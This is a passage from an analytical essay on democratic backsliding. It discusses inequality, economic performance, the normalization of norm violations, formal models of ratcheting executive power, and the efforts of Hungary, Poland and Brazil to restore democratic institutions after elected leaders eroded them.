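Their study includes only countries that did backslide, so it cannot show whether poor results raise the risk. In *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, Rau and Stokes compared 92 countries between 1995 and 2020, most of which did not backslide, and found that inequality was one of the strongest predictors of erosion. In their simplest model, the chance of being in decline in any given year is 4 percent for a country as equal as Sweden, 8.4 percent for one as unequal as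 the United States, and 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. National wealth was a weaker and less consistent predictor, and older democracies were no safer than young ones.

The two findings are partly compatible. Carothers and Hartnett asked whether inequality was rising before the election and whether it was higher than in neighbouring countries. In a Latin American country, inequality could be steady or falling, and no higher than in its neighbours, but still very high by world standards. But Rau and Stokes also find that changes in inequality within a country help to predict erosion, which is harder to reconcile with falling inequality in eight of the twelve cases.

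Rau and Stokes think inequality matters partly because it increases polarization and partly because people who feel left behind lose confidence in courts, legislatures and elections. A leader can then claim that little is lost by attacking these institutions. This resembles the complaint about an oligarchy in Latin America, and a few years of good growth might not resolve it.

Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni argue in *Delivering for Democracy* (2025) that delivering results is crucial to preventing backsliding. Carothers and Hartnett replied in *Beyond Performance* (2025) by comparing the United States with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The United States had the fastest growth per person from 2020 to 2024, yet it was the only one of the five in serious democratic trouble. Carothers and Hartnett also note that people in Greece, Italy, Japan and Spain have little trust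 in their governments, but their democracies have not backslid.

This dispute is mainly about how such leaders win office, but results may matter more for how they keep it. Even Carothers and Hartnett accept that Bukele and several others stayed popular partly by giving supporters what they wanted. They warn against taking that popularity at face value, though, because most of these leaders also manipulate public opinion.

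### What happened when results got worse

A leader can win re-election even after economic results worsen, as Erdoğan did in May 2023. Official inflation had passed 85 percent in October 2022 and was still about 44 percent in April 2023, but he won the run-off with 52 percent of the vote. Media control helped him. Carothers and Hartnett report that the state channel TRT gave his campaign 32 hours of coverage and his main challenger 32 minutes.

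But before the vote, Erdoğan raised the minimum wage by more than half, let over two million people retire early and gave households a month of free gas. The economy was also still growing by about 5 percent a year, so many voters had jobs even as prices soared. His victory shows that a leader can survive very high inflation, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when growth and benefits stop too.

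In Poland, support for the governing Law and Justice party fell even though it kept paying the child benefit and promised to raise it from 500 to 800 złoty. Its vote share dropped to 35 percent in October 2023, and it lost power. The main opposition leader, Donald Tusk, had called for the increase to start sooner. Because both sides promised the money, parents could vote the government out without expecting to lose the benefit. Broad benefits may therefore win less lasting loyalty than patronage does, because a rival can credibly offer to continue them.

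Several of these causes contributed to Orbán's defeat in April 2026. He had won easily in 2022, after the economy grew by about 7 percent in 2021 and his government refunded income tax to parents shortly before the vote. Inflation then rose above 25 percent in early 2023, the highest in the European Union, and the economy barely grew over the next three years. The EU also withheld billions of euros over concerns about corruption and the courts. The public works programme had shrunk to less than half its peak size, so fewer villagers depended on a mayor for work.

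In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) identifies corruption as a primary reason Fidesz lost support. Revelations about it multiplied in the year before the election, and Péter Magyar's party promised an agency to recover stolen public assets. Corruption may have made weak checks matter to people who had never cared about the Constitutional Court, because a voter who struggles to pay her bills can see what is wrong with a system that lets the prime minister's friends grow rich on public contracts.

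Stagnation, the scandals and a strong conservative challenger coincided, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed to Orbán's defeat. But a halt in payments cannot explain it, because in the autumn before the election he introduced cheap mortgages for first-time buyers and exempted mothers of three children from income tax, and he still lost heavily.

Venezuelans also turned against their government when oil revenue fell. The oil price dropped from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to less than $40 at the end of 2015, and that December the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the legislature. By then the government controlled the Supreme Court, which struck down almost every important law the new legislature passed. In 2017, President Maduro had a new constituent assembly elected, which took over the legislature's powers. He remained in office for years after losing the support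 that oil money had helped to buy.

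## How violations come to seem normal

In Svolik's model, voters dislike a leader's tenth violation of democratic rules as much as his first. In practice, their dislike may fade through normalization, in which people come to accept or expect violations they once objected to. This matters for premise 3 because if each step makes the next seem more ordinary, slowness itself weakens resistance.

Accepting a violation is different from expecting it. Someone can expect politicians to draw unfair districts and still want the practice banned. People use the word "normalization" for four processes that can happen separately.

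| Process | How it works | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People react less to a violation because they have seen many like it | People object less to a new violation after learning of earlier ones, even when no politician they trust defends it |
| Elite cues | Supporters adopt their leader's view of a violation | His supporters change their minds after hearing him, and other people do not |
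| Copying | Rivals take up a tactic once the other side has used it | A party adopts a tactic it had avoided soon after a rival does, and cites the rival's conduct |
| Precedent | Officials and judges treat the last breach as permission for the next | Orders or rulings rely on an earlier breach and would probably have gone differently without it |

Opinion polls can pick up habituation and elite cues but may miss copying and precedent. A party can copy a rival's tactic, or a court can build on an earlier breach, while most of the public still objects.

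### Supporters who follow their leader

Katherine Clayton and her co-authors tested elite cues using statements by Donald Trump. An early description of the project, *Does Elite Rhetoric Undermine Democratic Norms?* (2020), mentions a worry that his violations had become so familiar that the public no longer reacted to them. In a multi-wave survey, some respondents read a series of his tweets attacking the integrity of American elections.

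KPBS's *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (2026), quoting Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, reports that the tweets reduced trust in elections and made people more likely to believe elections are rigged, but only among Trump's supporters. The tweets had no measurable effect on support for political violence or on belief in democracy.

Elite cues explain this pattern better than habituation does, because habituation should also have affected people who disliked Trump. The tweets also seem to have changed what his supporters thought was happening more than what they thought was right. Someone who wrongly believes that the other party stole an election may support overturning the result because she cares about fair elections.

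Dolan (2023) describes a related experiment by Matthew Hall and James Druckman, who showed people either norm-violating tweets by Trump or tweets in ordinary presidential language. The norm-violating tweets made his supporters less committed to political inclusiveness and equality, but may have made his opponents more committed to the rule of law.

Both experiments tested a few tweets on people who had already heard Trump for years, so they may understate his influence. Over a longer period, Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) found that the share of Republicans who considered American elections free of pervasive fraud fell from 50 percent in February 2025 to 25 percent in July 2026, while Trump kept claiming that fraud was everywhere.

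Republicans' confidence in elections did not measurably change around Trump's national address on 16 July. Between early 2026 and July, however, their confidence that votes nationwide would be counted correctly fell from 70 to 58 percent, while Democrats' rose from 55 to 66 percent. Bright Line Watch suggests this may be partly because Democrats had become more likely to win Congress. People tend to trust elections they expect to win, so we cannot tell from the trend alone how much Trump's claims contributed.

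### Whether Americans became more tolerant

Since 2017, Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, has asked academic experts and the public to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The experts' average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest in the series, and recovered to 60 by July 2026. The public's average fell from 58 to 49 over the same period and was 52 in July 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) reports a similar drop in the American score on an index from the V-Dem Institute, which surveys scholars around the world, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025.

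On several measures, people became less willing to approve of violations, which suggests that they had not simply grown used to them. In October 2019 and July 2026, Bright Line Watch asked about "constitutional hardball", meaning tactics that the formal rules allow but that break with established norms. Support fell in both parties. Among Republicans, it fell by at least ten points for adding seats to the Supreme Court and for using the Department of Justice to investigate political opponents, although the Trump administration had by then prosecuted several of its critics. Trump was president during both surveys, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain the decline.

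Some of the drop is weak evidence about democratic commitment, because Democrats' support fell most, by 29 points, for making Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico states, which most experts consider a legitimate aim.

Other polls show growing objections. In a CNN poll from October 2025, 61 percent of Americans said Trump had overused presidential power, up nine points from February (Mint, *Democrats gain momentum for 2026 midterm elections amid declining support*, 2025). In a poll before the 2026 midterm elections, 61 percent said he was not committed to free and fair elections, up from 56 percent in 2025 (The Pulse of NH, *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted*).

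There are exceptions within each party. Bright Line Watch's *Violence, redistricting, and democratic norms in Trump's America* (2025) found Democrats more willing than in 2021 to support tactics such as illegal redistricting or shutting down Fox News, though none had majority support. Democrats had since lost the White House and both chambers of Congress, so desperation or anger could explain the change as well as habituation could. Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026) found that fewer Republicans considered free speech and limits on the executive important to democracy. Their own party controlled the executive, which makes such limits less appealing.

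The public as a whole therefore did not become more tolerant of violations while its leaders' conduct changed sharply. This is evidence against simple habituation, but only for a fast decline. The experts' rating dropped 14 points in five months, with constant news coverage. People might still get used to changes that arrive one at a time over a decade, as the changes in Hungary did.

### Standards that shift

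Ratings can also hide normalization. If people lower their standards as conditions get worse, their ratings stay the same. Bright Line Watch raised this possibility about its own experts in September 2025. Only one event since April ranked among the ten gravest threats of Trump's second term, which could mean that later events were milder or that the experts had become harder to shock.

As a partial check, experts in the surveys also rated fictional countries whose descriptions stayed the same. In September 2025, they gave the United States 54 and a fictional illiberal democracy 44. A few months later, the scores were 57 and 47. Both scores rose three points, so the American rise may reflect more generous marking rather than better conditions. It could also be chance.

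Democrats' memories suggest a larger shift. In July 2026 they rated American democracy in 2017 at 63, but Democrats surveyed in 2017 had given it only 56. Trump's first term may look better to them now that they can compare it with his second. But they also rated 2024 at 52, ten points lower than Democrats had at the time. If they were only comparing the past with a worse present, 2024 should have looked better too. Bright Line Watch thinks Trump's election victory late in 2024 affects how they remember the whole year.

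### Relief when the worst does not happen

A leader may be able to lower voters' standards deliberately. In Grillo and Prato's model, he gains support when voters are relieved that he did less than they feared. For example, he might attack a court and then stop short of taking it over.

A simplified version shows when this pays. Suppose that the initial attack does harm *s* and a full takeover would do harm *f*. After the attack, voters think there is a probability *p* that he will go all the way, so they expect a loss of (1 − *p*)*s* + *pf*. If he stops, they lose only *s*, which is *p*(*f* − *s*) less than they feared. If *k* is the weight they give to this pleasant surprise, he does better than a leader who left the court alone when

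*kp*(*f* − *s*) > *s*.

With *s* = 2, *f* = 10 and *k* = 1, if voters think a leader is equally likely to stop or go on, they feel 4 units of relief when he stops, against 2 units of harm. If they put the chance of a takeover at only 10 percent, they feel 0.8 units of relief, and he loses support. The tactic therefore works only when voters are quite unsure what he wants. A leader who does go all the way disappoints them both because the outcome is bad and because it is worse than they expected.

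Voters in this model still care about the court. The more harm they think a takeover would do, the more relieved they are when it does not happen. The leader ends up more popular after weakening the court, and if voters come to treat the weakened court as normal, he can repeat the move from there.

Poland followed a similar sequence in 2017. President Duda vetoed two judicial bills after protests, but signed revised versions of both that December. Public pressure may have forced the vetoes, though, which would make them a partial victory for the protesters rather than a way to manage expectations.

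American experts may also have been judging their democracy against what they feared would happen. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus expected them to rate it at about 50 at the end of 2025, but the first responses that winter averaged 60. Bright Line Watch suggests that the experts were reacting to Republican defeats in November's elections, which showed that the opposition could still win. This was good news, but a fair election probably would not have raised anyone's rating ten years earlier.

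### Rivals who answer in kind

Politicians may abandon a norm even if nobody's values change. Gretchen Helmke, Mary Kroeger and Jack Paine model parties that could each tilt elections in their favour, for example through redistricting. Grillo and colleagues class restraint in this model as a horizontal check, because the incumbent leaves the rules alone for fear of what his rivals will do when they hold power.

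In a made-up version, each party gets 10 units of benefit per term when both leave the rules alone. A party that tilts them first gets 14 that term, and its rival gets 4. After that both tilt, and each gets 7, because they spend their time fighting over the rules and the public trusts the results less. If a party values each term *δ* times as much as the one before, it holds back when

10/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 14 + 7*δ*/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 4/7.

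Each party must therefore value the next term at least 57 percent as much as the current one. Once one side has defected, the other does worse by continuing to hold back, getting 4 a term instead of 7.

Restraint is more fragile when one party has better opportunities to tilt the rules. If that party's voters live where redistricting helps it most, it might still get 9 units when both sides tilt the rules. It would then hold back only if it valued the next term at least 80 percent as much as this one. If it could get 10 or more, the threat of retaliation would not restrain it.

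Voters seem to apply a similar rule. In September 2025, while California's reply to the Texas plan was still pending, Bright Line Watch asked about redistricting outside the usual ten-year cycle. Among Democrats, 34 percent approved of their party redrawing a state's districts first, but 62 percent approved if Republicans had already done it elsewhere. More generally, 73 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans said their party could at least sometimes violate democratic norms if the other party had done so first. About two-thirds of each group said the other party should never respond in kind if their own had violated norms first. Such a rule can keep a conflict going, because parties often disagree about who started it.

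Copying a violation may still do less harm than leaving it unanswered. Experts expected to rate American democracy at 43 in 2027 if only Texas redrew its districts, and at 49 if California did too. In the model, retaliation also makes the original restraint possible.

As mid-decade redistricting became more common, Americans had more reason to expect it, but they did not come to accept it. By July 2026, many states had redrawn their districts or seriously debated it, yet public approval of the practice had fallen from 30 to 20 percent overall and from 52 to 34 percent among Republicans.

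Rude language may spread in a similar way. In *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, Törnberg and Chueri (2025) used a language model, checked against human judgments, to classify 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 democracies. The share of severely uncivil tweets rose from about 2.7 percent in 2017 to 5.8 percent in 2021–2022. Radical-right parties were the most uncivil throughout, but the share also rose from 0.9 to 4.4 percent for conservative parties and from 2.6 to 5.6 percent for social democrats. About 87 percent of the increase came from parties changing their behaviour, and little of it from uncivil parties becoming more prominent. Mainstream parties may have copied their radical rivals, but the increase could also reflect social media, which rewards every party for inflammatory posts. Even if mainstream parties did copy the insults, they may not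 be willing to copy an attack on the courts.

### Breaches that become precedents

The effect of precedent is harder to demonstrate, because a later breach may resemble an earlier one without depending on it. Hungary's government replaced its pandemic state of emergency with a wartime one in 2022, and the first may have made the second seem routine. But Orbán controlled parliament and could probably have obtained the second anyway.

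Two American rulings illustrate the same difficulty. In 2025, the Supreme Court issued a temporary emergency order in *Trump v. Wilcox* that expanded the president's power to remove members of the National Labor Relations Board. In 2026, it changed the law permanently in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overturning a 1935 decision that had protected the leaders of independent agencies from dismissal. However, some justices had criticised the 1935 decision years before, so the Court might have overturned it without the earlier order. The Court also ruled against Trump's attempt to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, so allowing some dismissals did not lead it to allow them all.

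About nine in ten of Bright Line Watch's experts called each of the two rulings a threat to democracy. But 67 percent considered the temporary order a serious or extraordinary threat, compared with 48 percent for the permanent change. The experts may have grown used to the idea, or they may have largely expected the second ruling.

### When bystanders penalize those who object

Violations can also persist because people who object to them are penalized. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2026) models a population with three kinds of behaviour. Disruptors break democratic norms, and defenders confront them. Non-punishers let the violations pass but penalize defenders for causing conflict. People tend to copy successful behaviour, so a behaviour spreads when its payoff is above the population's average.

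Topaz assumes that defenders would drive out disruptors if only those two groups were present. But non-punishers displace defenders, because they avoid the burden of staying vigilant. The outcome then depends on how well non-punishers do among disruptors.

In one version, non-punishers cannot spread among disruptors, and the population cycles. Defenders defeat the disruptors, non-punishers replace the defenders, and disruptors return because nobody confronts them. Each behaviour has a growth rate when it is rare among people it can displace, and a shrinking rate when it is rare among people who can displace it. If the product of the three shrinking rates exceeds the product of the three growth rates, the swings become more extreme. For example, if every shrinking rate is 0.2 and every growth rate is 0.1, each behaviour's period of dominance eventually lasts about eight times as long as its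 previous one. Swapping these rates makes the population settle with a third of people in each group.

In the other version, non-punishers and disruptors can each spread among the other and may live together permanently. Let *b* be the rate at which a few defenders would grow among disruptors, *a* the rate at which they would shrink among non-punishers, and *c* the rate at which a few disruptors would grow among non-punishers. Defenders die out if a few non-punishers would grow among disruptors at a rate of at least

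*bc*/(*a* + *c*).

With *b* = 2 and *a* = *c* = 1, this threshold is 1, so non-punishers can eliminate the defenders even when spreading among disruptors only half as fast as defenders would.

The cycle continues indefinitely only if rare behaviours never disappear completely. In Topaz's simulations with 1,000 people, the non-punishers usually died out first, and defenders took over the whole population in 73 percent of runs. When people occasionally adopted a behaviour at random, which allowed lost behaviours to return, disruptors kept regaining a majority.

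It is uncertain whether real bystanders behave as they do in the model. Voters often excuse violations by their own party, and Topaz cites studies in which uncivil televised arguments lowered political trust and extreme protest reduced support for movements. But nobody has directly tested whether the people who excuse violations also penalize objectors. In the United States in the 1960s, violence by protesters produced an electoral backlash while nonviolent protest did not, so lawsuits and peaceful marches may not bring the penalty that the model requires.

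### Silence from fear or fatigue

People who say nothing about a violation may still object to it. They may fear losing their jobs, be tired of politics, or believe protest is useless. Talking Points Memo's *Trump II Sends Democracy Worldwide Into a Tailspin* (2026) quotes a report by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy, which calls resistance in the United States "increasingly unsafe". After an assassin killed the conservative commentator Charlie Kirk in September 2025, more than 600 people were dismissed, suspended or investigated over what they said about his death. People who saw this might reasonably keep quiet on other subjects too.

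Anonymous surveys and secret ballots help distinguish acceptance from fear and exhaustion. A person who has accepted a violation should not object to it even in private. A frightened person may object in a survey and vote against the leader but avoid a demonstration. A tired person may also object in a survey but not bother to vote. In the CNN poll, 82 percent of the people most concerned about the state of democracy were extremely motivated to vote, which does not look like acceptance or exhaustion. An estimated 7 million Americans also joined protests on one day in October 2025, so fear did not keep everyone from demonstrating.

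Surveys become less reliable as repression grows, because people may not trust a promise of anonymity. When few people in a repressive country tell pollsters they oppose the government, the rest may accept it or may be afraid to object, and only a reasonably free vote might show which. Hungarians voted Orbán out in 2026, which suggests that many had never fully accepted his rule, although some who once did may have changed their minds when the economy stagnated.

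## How early steps make later ones harder to stop, and what restoration takes

By the time most citizens object to a leader, he may have become much harder to remove. Premise 4 is that lost checks are hard to restore. Voters first have to defeat the leader in elections he has tilted. His successor then has to rebuild courts, regulators and public media that the old leader's appointees still run. Hungarians defeated Orbán in April 2026, and the months since show how much a new government can repair and what that may require.

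### Supporting a leader who will be hard to remove

Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, ask how a catastrophe can happen gradually without the people it will hurt resisting in time. They argue that voters may understand each step and still have good reason to allow it.

In the model Grillo and colleagues set out, the leader starts without any unfair advantage, so at first he leaves office if voters turn against him. Each term he can subvert democracy, which raises the probability that he will stay in office against their wishes. The size of the increase is random, but the advantage never shrinks. Each election brings a new challenger, who either wants exactly what voters want or is an extremist whose policies they like less than the leader's.

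Some made-up numbers show why voters might let him do this. Suppose that the leader's policies cost voters 1 unit a term compared with their ideal, and that an extremist's would cost them 4. This term's challenger is an extremist, so removing the leader would cost voters 3 extra units. If they keep him, he tilts the rules so that he would survive an unfavourable vote 60 percent of the time. That hurts them next term only if a good challenger appears, which has a 40 percent chance, and the leader survives anyway. The expected loss is

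0.4 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.24.

Voters are better off keeping him, and they may face the same choice at the next election, when he is harder to remove. The example assumes that he governs the same way once he is secure. If security made him more corrupt, voters could lose far more than 0.24 units by keeping him.

*Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, calls this route "populism" and the other "polarization". Under polarization, voters oppose the leader whoever the challenger is, so he can stay in office only by subverting democracy. Because voters expect him to do so, they refuse to support him even against an extremist, which gives him still more reason to keep subverting democracy.

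In the model, democracy is stable when voters usually see challengers as neither much better nor much worse than the leader. If challengers are much worse, voters will not punish the leader for tilting elections. If they are much better, he expects to lose a fair election and has little reason to hold one. Between these extremes, voters are willing to remove a leader who tilts elections too far, and he has a good chance of winning if he does not.

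Luo and Przeworski add that voters must let more appealing leaders gain some security in office, presumably because a leader they like knows they would not remove him over a small advantage. So resisting every step does not keep democracy stable in this model. But voters still have to decide where to stop him, and each advantage they allow makes a later attempt to remove him less likely to succeed.

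A leader's own party could also stop him. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by James Hollyer and his co-authors in which the party is least willing to stop a charismatic leader, because it would probably lose the next election without him. Hollyer's model therefore links backsliding to popular leaders, while Luo and Przeworski's model also predicts it under very unpopular ones.

### How long removal takes

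If the ratchet gives a leader only some chance of surviving an unfavourable vote, it delays his removal but does not rule it out. Suppose he has a 60 percent chance of surviving each such vote. His chance of surviving two in a row is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, so voters who keep voting against him have a 64 percent chance of removing him within two elections. Within four elections, the chance is 87 percent. On average they need two and a half elections, or ten years if elections take place every four years.

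That conclusion depends on his advantage staying the same. Suppose he keeps adding to it, so that the chance of removing him halves at each election, from 40 percent to 20, 10, 5 and so on. The probability that voters have removed him is then 52 percent after two elections, 59 percent after four, and never more than 61 percent, however many elections follow. A tilted system may therefore only delay a leader's removal or may keep him in power permanently, depending on how fast he can go on tilting it.

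Hungary's experience is consistent with Orbán having a large advantage that had not become permanent. In 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, beat Fidesz by 16 percentage points, the first time since Orbán returned to power that another party had won more votes in a parliamentary election. Orbán conceded at once. However, a narrow defeat might not have removed him, and one election is not enough to estimate how likely he was to stay in power.

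### When each power becomes the base for the next

Howell, Shepsle and Wolton model institutions that could refuse a leader more power but might want him to have it in an emergency. Grillo and colleagues explain why the leader can keep asking for more. He gains nothing if a legislature refuses his first request, but if it grants the first and refuses the second, he keeps what he gained from the first.

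A simplified example shows how power can build up as fear of an emergency changes over time. Suppose a legislature wants the leader to have no extra power in normal times and 10 units in an emergency, and its losses grow with the square of the distance from what it wants. It must decide before it knows whether an emergency will come. If it puts the chance at 10 percent, its ideal is 1 unit, and it will accept anything up to 2, because 2 is no further from its ideal than 0.

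If the chance later rises to 30 percent, the legislature's ideal becomes 3 units. Refusing a request would now leave the leader with 2, so the legislature will accept anything up to 4. When the danger passes and the chance falls back to 10 percent, the legislature would prefer 1 unit, but it can only refuse further requests, so the leader keeps his 4. A legislature that could repeal its earlier grants would be in a much better position.

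Grillo and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Howell and Wolton in which a leader can expand his powers either by changing the law or by acting without clear authority. A legal change lasts, so whoever holds the office next can use it too. Voters who lean towards the leader and care a lot about policy may then support him more strongly, because they fear what his opponent would do with the same powers. In Hungary, the leader's opponent eventually gained the expanded powers.

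### What Hungary's new government could change

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, or 71 percent, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*. That is eight more than the two-thirds majority needed to change the constitution.

Most of this power came from the election law that Fidesz had written. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Tisza won about 70 percent of the seats with 54 percent of the vote. In 2022 Fidesz had won 67.8 percent of the seats with the same share of the vote. If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza could have passed ordinary laws in 2026 but not amended the constitution.

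Without a two-thirds majority, Magyar would have governed alongside officials he could not replace. President Tamás Sulyok, elected by a Fidesz parliament in 2024, could send bills to the Constitutional Court, which Orbán's ally Péter Polt led. The budget needed the consent of a three-member Fiscal Council, and the president could dissolve parliament if it passed no budget by 31 March. Orbán's appointees could therefore, in theory, have forced a new election. Portfolio's *Új választási rendszer jön, megszüntetné a győzteskompenzációt a Tisza* (2026) reports a Tisza politician's complaint that the National Election Commission still had members whom Fidesz had installed for nine-year terms.

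On 13 July 2026 Hungary's parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the vote (Associated Press, in ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). The amendment ended President Sulyok's term and set a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which forced Polt out. It also abolished the Fiscal Council's veto and reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, according to ProTV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.

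In August parliament elected András Baka as president. He had led the Supreme Court until Orbán's government cut his term short after he criticised its judicial reforms.

Some of the changes also strengthened checks on Magyar's own government. ČT24 cites Amnesty International's finding that judges gained more say over who leads the main judicial institutions. Constitutional Court judges may now elect their own president, and the court can again review some budget laws, a power it lost under Orbán.

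Public media changed even faster. In early July the government took the news programmes on state television and radio off air. According to the Irish Times, viewers saw a black screen with an apology for years of lying. When the main channel resumed broadcasting that evening, it showed *The Witness*, a 1969 satire that Hungary's communist government had banned for more than a decade. A new media law set up an independent supervisory council with members nominated by the government, the opposition and professional organisations.

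ČT24 reports that journalists' organisations found the choice of some council members opaque. Magyar also intervened in two appointments at the public broadcasters, after which the original choices changed. The foundation that received more than 400 pro-government outlets in 2018 was still intact in late November. A new media law can change the public broadcasters quickly, but private owners are harder to replace, as are the audiences and advertising contracts they built up over years.

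The government also recovered property that Orbán's government had moved beyond the state's direct control. It abolished sixteen public-interest foundations that did no university work, and says this returned assets with a book value of 1.28 trillion forints to the state.

In September the European Commission proposed releasing €4.2 billion of the EU money it had withheld. When the European Parliament debated Hungary on 24 November, the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, praised the reforms but listed remaining problems, including how courts allocate cases, weak oversight of secret surveillance and the opaque distribution of state advertising.

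### Poland and Brazil

Poland's voters removed Law and Justice in October 2023, after eight years in power, but Donald Tusk's coalition won only 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. With every member present, it takes 276 votes to override a presidential veto and 307 to amend the constitution. President Duda, an ally of the previous government, stayed in office until August 2025. When parliament passed bills to reform the Constitutional Tribunal, he sent them to the Tribunal itself, whose judges Law and Justice had chosen. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party backed, narrowly won the election to succeed him. In July 2026 The Irish Times contrasted Hungary's rapid changes with Poland's "institutional gridlock", since the president could still block important judicial reforms.

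Poland also has judges whose status is in dispute. From 2018, new judges needed a nomination from a council whose members were mostly picked by parliament. European courts found that this council was not independent of politicians, which cast doubt on more than 2,500 appointments. If each judge decides 200 cases a year, they issue half a million rulings annually. Cancelling their appointments would call all those rulings into question, but leaving the judges in place lets people who lose a case argue that no lawful court heard it.

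This problem grows each year, even if nobody takes another step against the courts. Litigants rely on the rulings when they marry, inherit houses and sign contracts, so a reformer who waits for a friendlier president will have more of these arrangements to sort out.

Brazil had less to undo because Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency in October 2022 after a single term, having appointed only two of the eleven Supreme Court judges. His supporters stormed government buildings the following January. The electoral court barred him from office until 2030, and in September 2025 a Supreme Court panel sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

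Bolsonaro had failed to capture the courts, so they could act against him, but critics questioned their methods. Prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill people including Alexandre de Moraes, one of the judges who convicted Bolsonaro.

In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (July 2026), Scheppele judged that Brazil, Poland and the United States were still moving between autocracy and democracy.

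### What a constitutional majority decided

Hungary's new Tisza government changed more in four months than Donald Tusk's government in Poland had in more than two years. Orbán had ruled twice as long as Law and Justice, which should have made repair harder because he had more time to appoint loyal people and rewrite laws. The main reason Hungary moved faster is that Tisza could amend the constitution, while Tusk needed the consent of a hostile president even for ordinary laws.

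Other differences helped too. Carothers notes that Tisza governs alone, while most oppositions that replace such a leader have to bargain with coalition partners. Fidesz also put up little resistance. Orbán and other leading party figures declined their seats in parliament, and only about 3,000 people joined a Fidesz protest against the amendment.

Hungary's advantage was also partly an accident of its voting system. Orbán had given the winner extra seats because he expected to win, and in 2026 those seats went to Tisza. A leader who relies on advantages that only his own side can use, such as friendly judges and television owners, would not hand his successor the same power, so other countries cannot count on the same advantage. Poland is probably the better guide for most new governments, which win an ordinary majority, and premise 4 holds up well there.

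Scheppele and Carothers assess Hungary's prospects differently. Scheppele thinks the damage is deeper than in Poland, Brazil or the United States, and that Magyar is unlikely to succeed. A new leader can't replace the whole government and judiciary, so he must work with people who took part in the old system or went along with it. The longer that system lasted, the fewer people remember anything else. She also cites research showing that most such recoveries are followed by another decline within five years.

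In September, Carothers judged the news good overall. He praised the government's energy and democratic intentions and called this the most hopeful moment in Hungarian politics in decades, although he expected the transition to be long and recovering stolen assets to be difficult.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Carothers was assessing four months of decisions, while Scheppele was asking whether democracy would last. Parliament can quickly restore a court's powers, but it takes much longer to find out whether the judges will use them against a popular government and whether the government will obey.

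### Restoring legality by irregular means

A government that wants to restore the rule of law may find that the lawful process depends on the people it wants to remove. Hungary's constitution allowed parliament to impeach the president, but the Constitutional Court would have conducted the process. Magyar could also have waited for President Sulyok's term to end in 2029, but that would have used up most of his own first term. He chose instead to change the constitution to end Sulyok's term.

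Human Rights Watch accepted that the new government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's stacking of institutions but objected to how it did so. The public had only five days to comment on the amendment. Human Rights Watch also compared the new retirement age for constitutional judges with Fidesz's 2011 attempt to force out senior judges. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because Fidesz abolished an earlier age limit in 2013 to keep five judges it preferred. Restoring that limit is easier to defend than removing one named president.

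Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July. He said he had no choice because it respected the letter of the law, but he warned that it set a "negative precedent", according to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026). His warning is sound, even though his critics say he failed to resist Orbán's attacks on democracy. The next party with two-thirds of the seats can also claim that the public has lost confidence in a president and remove him the same way. Baka, who benefited from the change, thought it justified if it led to a new constitutional order.

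Another amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in office, counting time served since 1990. Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026) complains that this bars only Orbán. The newspaper supports Fidesz, but the complaint is accurate, since nobody else has served that long. The rule will eventually limit Magyar too. Many democracies have term limits for presidents, but fewer count years served before the limit existed.

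The seventeenth amendment also bars people from running for parliament once they have served twelve years. According to Magyar Nemzet, this affects about half of the opposition groups' members and nobody in Tisza, which is a new party. Several American states also limit their legislators' terms, so the Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi exaggerates when he says, as quoted in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), that other countries leave such choices to voters. He has a stronger case against applying the limit to past service. Gergely Gulyás resigned as leader of the Fidesz group in parliament because the rule will keep him out of the next election.

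Tusk's government in Poland could not change the constitution, so it relied on contested readings of existing law. In December 2023 the culture minister used company law to replace the managers of public television, bypassing the council that Law and Justice had created to appoint them. The government later stopped publishing the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings because it considered some of the judges unlawfully appointed. Law and Justice had also refused to publish rulings in 2016. The new government had better reasons, but both governments decided for themselves which rulings counted.

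A government trying to restore democracy may have to either bend the rules or leave its predecessor's appointees in control for years. Hungary's government acted within its formal powers but wrote rules aimed at particular people, while Poland's stretched the law because it could not change it. Hungary may rebuild independent courts and a free press within a term or two, but its government has already bent the rules to do so, which makes the case weaker evidence against premise 4.

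One way to judge irregular measures is by whom they restrain. Restoring the Constitutional Court's power over budget laws made Magyar's government easier to check. Removing Sulyok weakened only the government's opponents, at least until the court and the new president show that they are independent. A sincere democrat and a new autocrat would both have wanted Sulyok gone, so observers can learn little about Magyar's intentions from the removal.

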